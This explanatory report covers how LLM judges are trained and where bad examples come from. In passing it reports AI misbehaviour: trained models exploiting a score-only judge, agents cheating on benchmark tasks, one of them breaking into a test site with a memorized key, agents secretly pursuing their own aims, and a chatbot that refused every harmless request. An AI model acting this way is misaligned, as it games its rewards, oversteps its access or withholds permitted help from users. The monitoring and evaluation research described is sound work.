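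Reinforcement learning suits judgments that take several steps of reasoning, when the gold set contains verdicts but no written reasons to imitate. The judge writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches the label. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, the judge assesses the same item several times, and each attempt gets an advantage relative to the others:

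advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of eight attempts reach the right verdict and receive a reward of 1, and the other two receive 0. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training makes the judge more likely to produce the text of the right attempts and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that item.

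Developers can build other requirements into the reward. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to pick the better of two answers. When it rewarded an 8-billion-parameter judge only when the judge was right in both orders of presentation, the share of verdicts that flipped with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of 0 to 9 and a reward of 1 − (judge's score − label)²/81. An error of one level lowers this reward by about 0.01 and an error of five levels by about 0.31, so, unlike a pairwise reward, it also penalizes scores that are consistently too high or too low.

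### From changing every weight to changing none

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the training program keeps extra numbers for each weight.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and trains a small correction beside each chosen weight matrix W. In the version that Alderete and colleagues used, the judge computes with

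W + (α/√r) · B · A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 contains about a million numbers, while B and A together contain 32,768 when r is 16. B starts at zero, so the judge initially behaves exactly as it did before.

At conventional settings, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points in this study. On one of the two models, the researchers also used the same search for both methods to choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the gap disappeared. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, even very small adapters perform about as well as full updates. A developer with limited hardware therefore loses little performance by using LoRA, provided the learning rate is tuned.

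Soft prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors placed before these. They don't correspond to words, and training adjusts them directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a soft prompt of 32 vectors contains 131,072 numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights. It works like a written prompt but is learned from labels, through the same kind of training as the other two methods.

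### From JudgeLM to judges that reason

JudgeLM and Prometheus, both from October 2023, were among the first open trained judges. Their developers wanted an alternative to GPT-4, which was expensive and could change without notice. Training taught JudgeLM the basic task of scoring as well as a standard to score by. Before training, a 13-billion-parameter model failed to produce a usable pair of scores on 77% of the test questions, and afterwards no JudgeLM model failed on any.

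Training on more labels improved JudgeLM's agreement with the reference verdicts, but using a larger model improved it more. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed on 75.9% of pairs after training on 3,500 examples and on 83.7% after training on 100,000. The 33-billion-parameter version reached 85.4% with only 3,500. On a separate test set with human labels, the largest judge agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, its teacher.

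Zhu and colleagues also found that trained judges depend on the format they were trained in. A judge trained without reference answers got worse when the prompt included one, falling from 75.9% to 73.1%, although a reference should make grading easier. Mixing both formats in training removed the problem. Training on each pair of answers in both orders also made verdicts more consistent when the answers were swapped.

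In 2025, many researchers turned to reinforcement learning. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on JudgeLM's data, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. On the human-labelled test set, agreement was 64.0% before training, 73.6% after supervised training and 78.3% after reinforcement learning. On JudgeLM's own test set, where the labels were more like the training labels, reinforcement learning scored less than 2 points higher than supervised training. They attribute the advantage to reasoning, because supervised training had helped least on kinds of questions that need it, but that trend is based on only five categories. Whitehouse and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with an older method that trains on a fixed collection of better and worse judgments. Using the same 22,000 pairs, their 8-billion-parameter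 judge trained with reinforcement learning was right on 59.8% of a benchmark's comparisons, and the one trained with the older method was right on 54.1%.

Other results suggest a smaller role for reinforcement learning itself. Liu and colleagues first trained judges to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then applied reinforcement learning. The main effect of the second stage was to reduce malformed replies from 5–10% to less than 1%. They measured agreement with the larger model by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. An 8-billion-parameter judge reached 0.89 with both stages and 0.86 with reinforcement learning alone. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score reached 0.88 after supervised training. Even so, every model trained on rewards from a score-only judge ended up exploiting it.

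*CompassJudger-2* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its developers sampled many written judgments, kept those with the correct verdict as supervised training data, and added a reward-based loss on the verdict. A developer with a human gold set could do the same, since the judge generates the reasoning and humans need to provide only the verdicts.

### Thirty-two vectors against two hosted judges

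Most of these judges learned from labels that other models had produced, but the soft-prompt study by Janusko and colleagues used human ratings. Three people had rated each reply of a shopping chatbot from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers used four frozen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. For each of the twelve combinations of model and rating dimension, they trained a separate set of 32 vectors on 9,615 dialogue turns and tested it on 1,941 others.

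Agreement with the human ratings rose in all twelve combinations, and rose most where the untrained judge had been worst. The smallest Qwen model's alpha on bias rose from −0.762 to 0.746. In most combinations, more than 94% of the trained judge's scores were within one level of the human score. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model surpassed two hosted judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three dimensions, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama model stayed below both.

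The comparison with the hosted judges is less impressive than it sounds, because those judges received only a short rubric, without examples or the longer guideline the human raters used. The trained judges had the same short rubric plus thousands of labels. The study shows that a small trained judge can beat a stronger model given little information about the local standard, but it did not test how well GPT-5.6 Terra would have done with a good prompt.

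Janusko and colleagues also tried two starting points for the vectors, random numbers and the text of a short instruction, and reported whichever did better on the test set. This inflates the headline results somewhat. The effect is probably small for the larger Qwen model, whose results had a standard deviation of at most 0.015 across training runs with either starting point, but one result for the smallest Llama model was very unstable. The researchers did not compare soft prompts with LoRA or with examples in the prompt.

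### Learning the task or remapping the scale

Training might teach a judge to detect something in the outputs that it missed before, or only to convert what it already detected into the raters' numbers. The toxicity results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model mentioned earlier that partly reversed the scale, help distinguish these possibilities.

| What the judge had | Alpha with human ratings |
|---|---|
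| Short rubric | −0.539 |
| Short rubric, with its scores reversed afterwards | 0.391 |
| Raters' guideline | 0.644 |
| Short rubric and trained vectors (average of three runs) | 0.752 |
| Trained vectors without a rubric (average of three runs) | 0.583 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the judge's reversed scale, which requires no new understanding of toxicity. The guideline raised the judge's result from −0.539 to 0.644 without any training, and the trained vectors reached 0.752. The difference between 0.644 and 0.752 is a fairer measure of what the labels added than the full rise from −0.539.

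Some of the benefit might have come from disrupting a judge that kept giving the same few scores. To test this, the researchers placed untrained random vectors in front of the rubric. These sometimes improved the worst judges, but the trained vectors did better in nearly every condition, so the labels contributed to the improvement.

The researchers removed the rubric to test whether the vectors could convey the task by themselves. For the larger Qwen model, agreement did not fall on any dimension and rose by 0.03 to 0.08. In this test, though, they took the most likely of the five digits instead of letting the judge write its answer, which may explain the rise. Llama 3.1 8B did worse without the rubric on every dimension. At least for Qwen, the vectors encoded what to rate as well as how to use the scale.

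The researchers also applied the toxicity vectors to 940 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless text unrelated to shopping. Agreement improved for all four models, to 0.619 for the larger Qwen model and 0.410 for Llama 3.1 8B. Merely learning that chatbot replies usually get a 4 or a 5 could not have produced this improvement. But it does not prove that the judges understand toxicity better, because learning which end of the scale means "toxic" would improve agreement on any toxicity dataset.

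*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities more directly. The researchers had 21 judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and also pick an overall winner. After excluding two judges that strongly preferred answers in one position, they found that even judges who picked different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which attributes matter. The researchers then kept each judge's attribute comparisons unchanged and used labelled pairs to fit new weights for combining them into a verdict.

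The table compares this reweighting with LoRA for four judges. It shows the percentage of test pairs on which each judge chose the labelled winner, with 256 training labels from each of 17 data sources and with the full training set of about 37,500 pairs.

| Judge | Unadapted | LoRA, 256 | Reweighting, 256 | LoRA, full | Reweighting, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
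| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With few labels, changing only the weights a judge gives its existing comparisons worked better than LoRA for every judge, and LoRA made two of them slightly worse. With the full set of labels, LoRA overtook reweighting on the three Qwen models, so it must have learned something that reweighting could not express. Reweighting is also weakest where judges disagree on the individual comparisons. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The labels came from a mixture of people, models and benchmarks, so the experiment measures how well judges adapt to a given standard, which was not always a human one.

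Together, the two studies suggest that training on a small gold set will mainly fix how a judge uses the scale and what it prioritizes. A developer can often fix these with less effort by rewriting the rubric or correcting the scores, so those methods are worth trying first.

### Training a judge to read its criteria

A judge trained on a single standard has that standard fixed in its weights. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) instead trained a 13-billion-parameter model to apply a rubric that the user supplies in the prompt. They trained it on 100,000 answers graded under 1,000 different rubrics, and included the relevant rubric and a reference answer in every input.

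Prometheus's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.860 on rubrics that were not in its training data and 0.861 on rubrics that were. A comparison model trained on only 12 broad rubrics reached 0.454, hardly better than with no training, although its training data differed in other ways too. Prometheus did worse on new kinds of questions than on new rubrics. Its correlation with GPT-4's scores fell to about 0.47 on two outside benchmarks with shorter questions.

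Later judges have developed this idea. *R3* (2025) attaches a rubric to every training example and varies the wording so that the judge does not depend on particular phrases. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write a rubric for each question and another to choose between two answers using that rubric. The judge in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted average of these verdicts. Shieldstral takes its criterion as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, covered later, reads a whole written policy.

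These judges combine the two methods, learning how to grade in training and taking the standard from the prompt. The prompt matters less when training has already fixed the standard. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each question raised its alpha from 0.42 to 0.61 before training, but only from 0.88 to 0.90 after training on a single standard. A trained judge's prompt can also include good and bad examples, but JudgeLM's trouble with unfamiliar formats suggests that some of the training inputs should then include examples too.

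### What training costs

Labels are usually the largest expense in fine-tuning a judge. The soft-prompt study used three ratings for each of 9,615 turns, or 28,845 ratings per dimension. At 30 seconds per rating, that would take about 240 hours per dimension. Narrow tasks can need far fewer labels. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trained small adapters on one search topic each, with a starting set of 256 human judgments, and they reached an alpha of 0.81 to 0.88. In *JudgeProfile*, 256 labels per source barely helped LoRA, but those labels had to cover a much wider range of questions.

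Computing time depends on the training objective. Liu and colleagues needed about 10 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 80 processor-hours, for one supervised pass over roughly 164,000 examples. At that rate, a pass over 1,000 examples would take about half a processor-hour. Their reinforcement learning took about 640 processor-hours for every 100 steps, and the best judges needed 100 to 200 steps. Reasoning also makes each verdict slower. The strongest 8-billion-parameter judge generated nearly 1,000 tokens before its verdict.

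All these methods, including soft prompts, require access to the model's internals, so in practice the developer needs an open model or a provider that offers fine-tuning. Replacing the model means training again, because the result is specific to the model it was trained on. Janusko and colleagues did not test whether their vectors work on another model, and they recommend treating each set as specific to one model and one task. Changing the standard usually requires new labels as well as another training run, whereas the developer of a prompted judge can edit a sentence or swap an example.

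Once trained, a judge takes little compute to run, because it needs no examples in its prompt and a small model may be enough. The smallest JudgeLM graded 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100s when it gave only scores, and in 50 minutes when it also wrote reasons.

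## Where do bad examples come from, and do people have to curate them?

Bad examples are usually harder to collect than good ones, because capable models meet many criteria most of the time. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built judges to read the logs of AI agents taking benchmark tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. Ordinary logs contained few clear cases. Measuring how many flaws a judge catches takes about 100 confirmed cases, so if one log in ten has the flaw, people must read about 1,000 logs.

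A useful bad example should also fail only one criterion, so that the reason for the verdict is clear. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an output fails one particular criterion and meets the other nine is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. A developer would have to label about 320 outputs to expect ten such examples for each criterion. Real failures tend to occur together, which makes such examples even rarer.

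Some failures are too dangerous to wait for, such as a medical chatbot giving a patient fatal advice. The developer needs to know beforehand whether a judge can recognize such advice. A collection of failures can also be dangerous, because someone could use it to train a model to misbehave. For this reason, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, plan to review every request for their full dataset of AI misbehaviour.

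### How many bad examples a judge needs

A prompted judge needs only a few bad examples in its prompt. The human-rights judges described earlier had two, and a balanced prompt with ten examples has five. The developer needs more bad examples than this to find the judge's mistakes and test it. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends tuning a prompt on 30 to 50 labelled outputs, for instance 10 passes and 20 failures, and keeping another 20 outputs for a final test. The tutorial favours failures because its judge is meant to catch them. Copying this tuning mix into the prompt could skew the verdicts.

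A trained judge needs hundreds or thousands of labelled good and bad outputs. Yang and colleagues trained one on 153,581. Writing failures by hand is hardly practical at that scale, and sampling them from a model is slow. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), about training a model to reason about sound, compares two ways of getting faulty reasoning from 50,000 questions. Sampling the model's own mistakes gave 4,100 usable items, while having another model write mistakes on request gave 31,400.

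### Near misses

A blank answer to the sodium question fails the inner-shell criterion, but it would fail almost any other criterion too, so a judge that sees it as a bad example learns very little about inner shells. The judge learns more from the near miss about the positive atom, because little else is wrong with that answer.

The Chrome tutorial includes a near miss from design. An app suggests mottos and colours for businesses, and a cosmetic dentist asks for a look that is clean, professional and bright. The app suggests a bright yellow as the main colour. The motto passes both of its criteria, but the colours fail because yellow reminds people of stained teeth. A judge that checked only whether the colours matched the requested adjectives would probably accept them.

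The idea of learning from near misses is older than language models. Around 1970, Patrick Winston wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from structures made of toy blocks. When shown two touching pillars under a lintel, which are almost an arch, the program could learn that the pillars must stand apart.

### Five sources and what else they teach

Failures from a model's own logs resemble what the judge will grade, but the way a developer searches the logs can skew which failures are found. Mohl and colleagues used two existing judges to choose logs for human review, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged logs per benchmark. Their 742 reviews still confirmed only 10 to 62 cases of each flaw. The unflagged logs were essential because one of the judges, GPT-5.4, caught an estimated 25% of the cases in which a task left the required answer format unclear. A developer who reviewed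 only the logs it flagged would miss most such cases, and a new judge trained on the remaining examples could learn to miss them too.

People can write an example of exactly the failure that is missing, but they make different mistakes from models. On the forums that Gao and Das used, a human reply might get a low rating for being rude or advertising something, which chatbots rarely do. A judge that learned from such replies might look for rudeness and miss the blandness more typical of chatbots.

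A developer can also make a bad example by damaging a good output. In the chemistry example, the good answer says that the second electron "has to come out of the full shell underneath". Replacing that sentence with "The next is harder to remove" deletes the required point and leaves the rest alone. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) automates this for testing judges. For an agent's log, one model plans the edits, a second makes them one message at a time, and a third keeps a running summary so that later messages fit the earlier changes. Another model can check that the log now breaks the rubric.

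If a model has edited only the bad examples, the judge may learn to identify them by the phrases that model often uses. One remedy is to have the same model paraphrase the good outputs without changing their meaning. Dev and colleagues already produce such paraphrases, but they use them to check that a judge's score stays the same.

Bad examples can also come from putting a model under pressure to misbehave. Yang and colleagues added a misleading cue to a question, such as a user's confident claim that a wrong answer was right. They kept the response as a bad example only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested answer with it. This excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. A judge might still learn that a suspicious request means a bad response, so for cases where a model cheats on a task's goal, they required both a good and a bad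 response to the same request, including the cue.

The easiest source of bad examples is the model's default answer. Gao and Das paired highly rated human replies with whatever the model wrote without examples, and labelled the model's reply as the less preferred one. This improved the model's writing about as much as using low-rated human replies. Doing this is risky for a judge, because it might learn that text written by a model is bad, and all the outputs it later grades could be written by models. Default answers can also be good, so a developer should use only those that people have rejected.

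### Do failures made to order transfer to real ones?

Results with synthetic failures are mixed. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) used prompted judges, and chose and improved their prompts using synthetic cases of agents secretly pursuing their own aims. Prompts that did well on these cases generally also did better in more realistic tests.

Training on failures that are easy to produce worked less well for Yang and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on pairs of secure and insecure programs, and its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But it then missed 86% of cases where a program cheated on its task, up from 49% before training. After training on the full dataset, which did not cover this kind of cheating, the model still missed 70%. That training also reduced false alarms overall, so the increase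 in misses may be partly because the judge became more reluctant to flag anything.

Yang and colleagues also put a few labelled examples in the prompts of four other judges. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate fell from 36% to 18%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the published rates, changed by less than 0.15 for three of the judges and rose from 0.8 to 1.1 for the fourth, Qwen3-14B. As in the human-rights experiment, the examples mostly changed how readily a judge flagged an output.

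Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared human and artificial mistakes more directly in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, and had language models write another 224 while role-playing as students. Experts graded both sets by the same procedure. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the experts' score.

| Judge | Answers by models | Answers by students |
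|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

People could grade the students' answers fairly consistently. A second person regraded 50 of them and gave the same score on 82%. Messy presentation also explains little of the gap. The researchers took 72 answers that Gemini had misjudged by two or more points and rewrote them in a standard form, but Gemini still misjudged 89% of them by that much. The models' mistakes resembled each other more than the students' did, which may have made them easier to recognize. Showing the judges two graded answers to the same problem did not help much, and Qwen and Gemini still matched the experts on fewer than 40% of the students' answers.

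A developer who had tested Gemini only on the artificial answers would have expected about two exact matches in three, but would have got little more than one in three on answers written by people. Developers of a judge for chatbot replies should likewise test it on that chatbot's own mistakes, since mistakes by people could mislead them just as much. Mao and colleagues did not train a judge on either kind of mistake, so their experiment does not show how much the source of the examples matters in training.

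### What a model learns from wrong answers

If bad examples taught much more than good ones, a developer could make do with fewer. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured this for models that answer multiple-choice questions. They trained two LoRA adapters on the same base model, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. To choose an option, they compared how likely each adapter found it:

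score = ln P(option | adapter trained on right answers) − ln P(option | adapter trained on wrong answers)

Suppose the question is which substance is a compound, and the first adapter gives "salt water" a log-likelihood of −1.0 and "table salt" −1.1. On its own, it would wrongly choose salt water. If the second adapter gives them −0.6 and −1.6, subtracting its values from the first adapter's gives scores of −0.4 and +0.5, which makes table salt the choice. The second adapter helps because it has learned to give tempting mistakes a high likelihood.

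Hamdan and Yuret tested Mistral 7B on school science questions. Its accuracy was 60% before training, 66% after training on 6,615 right answers, and 81% with the second adapter as well. Most of the extra gain came early, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. They conclude that, in this phase of training, a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as a right one. They think the wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has, because a few dozen are too few to teach it much science.

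Plausible mistakes, taken from the wrong options for the same question, helped most, followed by answers to other science questions and then unrelated text. Unrelated text still raised accuracy to about 70%, so part of the gain must come from comparing two adapters rather than from the content of the wrong answers.

On a second dataset, HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right ending for a short text, accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. But people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the second adapter may partly have learned to recognize machine-written text rather than wrong endings. This cannot explain the result on the science questions, because their wrong options come from school exams.

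The tenfold figure should not be applied to judges. Hamdan and Yuret trained models to answer questions, and the figure describes only one stretch of the learning curve. Every test prompt also contained 25 correctly answered questions, so the model always had good examples.

Wrong answers in a prompt can lower a model's scores. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, gave GPT-3.5 one right and one wrong worked answer before each question. On all seven datasets, it scored 2 to 8 points lower than with two randomly chosen right answers. Some of that loss came from choosing examples by similarity. Compared with two right answers also chosen by similarity, the mixed pair did equally well on three datasets and 1 to 4 points worse on the other four. A model that has to answer may copy the mistake it sees. A judge's task is different because it should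 imitate the verdict, and the verdict on a bad example is correct.

### Bad completions made to order at OpenAI

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI developed a fuller way to produce and use bad examples in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted a judge that could score a chatbot's replies to unsafe requests during reinforcement learning. Human raters had applied the company's policy unevenly. When users were in distress, some raters preferred replies that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere.

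They first divided the policy into 21 yes/no statements about a reply, called propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticizes the user". Rules then specified which combinations were desirable. For instance, a firm refusal should apologize briefly and state that the model cannot help, without lecturing the user.

The propositions also served as instructions for writing bad replies. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the researchers could ask a model for one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one reply that gave the user the forbidden content. The model had been trained only to be helpful, so it would produce the forbidden content when asked. Automatic filters checked that each reply had the intended features, and the model tried again if a reply failed.

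To calibrate the judge, the researchers generated a separate set of 518 replies and labelled every relevant proposition themselves. They gave the judge a prompt with a few examples, had it classify these replies, read its mistakes, revised the prompt by hand, and repeated the process. The table shows the average accuracy for judges of four sizes.

| Training compute relative to the largest judge | Accuracy |
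|---|---|
| 0.001% | 43.8% |
| 0.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.5% | 74.8% |
| 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest judge did worse than chance. It was right about insulting language on only 2% of replies, presumably because it answered "yes" almost every time. Careful labels and prompts could not make up for such a weak model. The largest judge was least accurate, at 83%, when deciding whether a reply fully complied with the request, which takes more understanding than spotting an apology. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the set they had used to tune the prompts.

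For comparison, OpenAI also trained a reward model, a type of trained judge, on replies that people had collected and rated. The first chatbot trained with it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Although the people curating the data had instructions to collect varied replies, only a third of the data for harmless requests included a needless refusal as a bad example. Most refusals in the training data were appropriate, and the reward model gave refusals nearly the maximum score whether or not they were appropriate. The researchers fixed this by adding refusals from a list of about 50 to the data as bad examples.

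### Writing, selecting and labelling

Models can do most of the writing of bad examples, but people may still need to review and edit them. Dev and colleagues reviewed every altered output. On three simpler benchmarks, each with only ten source outputs, they accepted them all unchanged. On agent logs, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 that GPT-4o had tried to make worse, but only 2 of the 16 it had tried to improve. Dev and colleagues mainly blame GPT-4o's safety training, which made it less likely to write bad behaviour. With a less restricted model, like the one at OpenAI, reviewers might have had less to edit.

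Selection can also be largely automatic once someone has decided which failures the set should cover. OpenAI's filters and the test with and without a misleading cue both discard unsuitable examples without a person reading them. But a person who knows how the product is used should list the failures, because a filter cannot detect that a category is missing.

People are hardest to replace in labelling. An output written to break a particular criterion comes with a label, but that label only records what the writer was supposed to do. The writer may have failed to break that criterion, or broken a second one by accident. A strong model can check this when the criterion is clear. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), about training small judges to compare answers with a reference, reports that labels from a model were a reliable substitute for human ones, and that some disagreements were human reading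 errors. But a model cannot supply a convention it has never seen, such as how many errors a group of essay raters counts as "some".

Models can therefore reasonably write many candidates and filter out the obvious rejects, while people label the ones that go into the prompt. Labeling five bad examples for a prompt takes a few minutes. For a training set of thousands, people can label a random sample and check how often they disagree with the automatic labels. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, covered in the next section, also rely on synthetic training data.

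### When labellers disagree

The most useful bad examples are often the ones people argue about. One agent that Mohl and colleagues studied broke into a test website with a secret key it had apparently memorized from its training data. Neither the human reviewer nor the two judges could confidently classify this as a flaw in the test or a fair use of public knowledge. The team discussed such cases until they agreed. Yang and colleagues were stricter and kept a case of cheating only if two reviewers independently agreed on it.

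Keeping only unanimous cases gives cleaner labels, but it removes many near misses. A judge can then score well on the test and still fail on the borderline outputs the developer wanted examples for. A better approach is to have two people label each borderline output separately and write down their reasons. If they disagree but can settle it, the reason often belongs in the criterion as an extra sentence. If they can't settle it, the output should stay out of the prompt, because either verdict would teach the judge one person's opinion as the rule.

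Labellers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict. The reviewers of the agent logs could see what the judges had written about the test cases. This helped them find flaws deep in long logs, but it may also have biased their labels toward the judges' verdicts and made the judges look more accurate.

### Keeping examples out of the test

An output that appears in the prompt with its label can't also be used to test the judge, because the judge can copy the verdict. Suppose a developer has 50 labelled outputs, puts ten in the prompt and tests the judge on all 50. If the judge copies those ten verdicts and is right on 70% of the other 40, its measured agreement will be 38 out of 50, or 76%, which is six points higher than its agreement on new outputs.

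Artificial failures make leaks between development and test sets easier to overlook. A damaged answer shares most of its words with the original, so both belong in the same set, along with any paraphrases. When a benchmark supplied logs for both development and testing, Mohl and colleagues split the logs by task. Outputs that a developer has read to improve the prompt are also no longer a fair test, even if they never appear in the prompt.

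The final test also needs enough outputs to measure agreement precisely. If a judge agrees with people on 17 of the 20 outputs that the Chrome tutorial sets aside, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Twenty outputs are enough to reveal a badly overfitted prompt, but too few to show which of two decent prompts is better.

When real failures are scarce, they are most useful in the test set. Mohl and colleagues used artificial flaws to develop their judges but excluded those flaws from every reported result. If a judge has learned the style of the model that edited in the flaws, it will also do well on new examples from that model, and only failures from other sources will expose the problem.

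## Given the same labels, which method brings a judge closest to human verdicts?

With thousands of labels, fine-tuning tends to bring a judge closest to human verdicts. With a few dozen or a few hundred, fitting a small correction to the judge's scores has worked better than putting the labels in the prompt, and sometimes better than fine-tuning. The evidence for both claims is thin because few researchers have compared these methods using the same model and the same labels.

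A fair comparison would use the same base model, labelled outputs, test set and wording of the criterion for both methods. Otherwise, one judge may do better because its base model is more capable, or because it was given a detailed guideline rather than a short rubric.

The number of labels is the hardest thing to keep equal between the two methods, because a prompt cannot fit thousands of them. A developer with 1,000 labels can fine-tune on all of them, or put ten in the prompt and use the other 990 to find out which ten work best. Both approaches use the same labels, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a judge trained on 1,000 labels with a prompt whose author had only ten.

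### Grading chemistry answers

RiceChem, the set of student answers from earlier sections, allows a comparison based on human labels, with four exam questions and 27 yes/no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash judge one criterion at a time, first without examples and then with five, chosen to balance the two verdicts. They tested it on 819 verdicts from the same data split the dataset's creators used in 2024, so that they could compare their results with the earlier ones.

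| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples (2024) | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no examples | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, five examples | 80.7% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2024) | 86.8% |

RoBERTa, released in 2019, is a small language model that classifies text but cannot write it. Even its large version has well under a billion parameters. It still matched about 50 more of the 819 human verdicts than Gemini did with five examples in its prompt. Adding those examples corrected 54 of Gemini's verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 22. The 819 verdicts come from only about 120 students' answers, so they are not independent, and Rao and Callison-Burch do not claim that the gain is statistically significant.

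RoBERTa's lead is more impressive because Gemini is by far the stronger model. But RoBERTa learned from 80% of the dataset, or roughly 6,700 graded verdicts, while each Gemini prompt had five examples. Different teams also ran the two experiments, with their own prompts and settings. No one fine-tuned Gemini on the same answers or put hundreds of them in its prompt, so the 6-point gap can't be attributed to training alone.

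The test also favors a trained judge. RoBERTa was trained and tested on answers to the same four questions, so it could learn how the graders applied each of the 27 criteria. Its score is weak evidence of how well it would grade answers to a new question.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested three judges on 80 chatbot conversations, each scored on six criteria, and took the examples for the prompt from 20 other conversations. A language model wrote the reference labels. Removing three examples from the prompt lowered exact agreement with those labels by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, and raised it by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version once, so some of these differences may be noise. Agreement varied far more between judges, from 19% for Llama to 60% for Gemini.

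### Screening for chemical-weapons information

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and training for judges that block information about chemical weapons. The researchers started with a list of rules, called a constitution, describing restricted content and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then wrote requests covering the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies. People wrote the rules but did not grade each output, so the experiment measures how well a judge learns a written policy.

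The researchers trained two judges from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for requests and one for replies, and compared them with prompted judges based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompted judges got instructions alone, instructions to reason first, or 32 examples from the training data. Each set of judges guarded the same chatbot against attempts to get around its safeguards. The chatbot blocked 14% of these attempts on its own and more than 95% with the trained judges. All the prompted judges blocked fewer attempts, refused more ordinary requests and used more computation than the trained judges. The trained judges raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

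In another test, Sharma and colleagues varied the number of examples in Sonnet's prompt. They chose the examples from training items that Sonnet had misjudged without examples, dropped any that reached 1,000 tokens, and alternated equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. With more examples, Sonnet generally caught more harmful content at the same false-alarm rate, but it still did not match the smaller trained judge.

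This comparison is fairer than the one on RiceChem because one team ran it, the labels came from one pool, and the prompted judge had the stronger base model. For screening requests, the trained judge and the prompted judge without examples also had the same instructions. The trained judge still had far more data, since training used the whole pool, including long items that the prompt left out.

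Some of the gap may also come from the models' earlier training. Sharma and colleagues started from the raw version of Haiku, which had not yet been trained to be a helpful and harmless chatbot. Starting from the chatbot version gave worse results, probably because its training on a broad notion of harm conflicted with the narrow rules about chemical weapons. Sonnet was already a chatbot, so it presumably had the same problem when prompted as a judge, and 32 examples may not have been enough to overcome it.

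Adding good examples based on the rules for permitted content to the training data improved the detection of harmful content by over 40% at a fixed false-alarm rate, even though the training set already included plenty of ordinary harmless text. A judge can learn the boundary of restricted content from harmless chemistry questions, just as it can from near misses on the other side.

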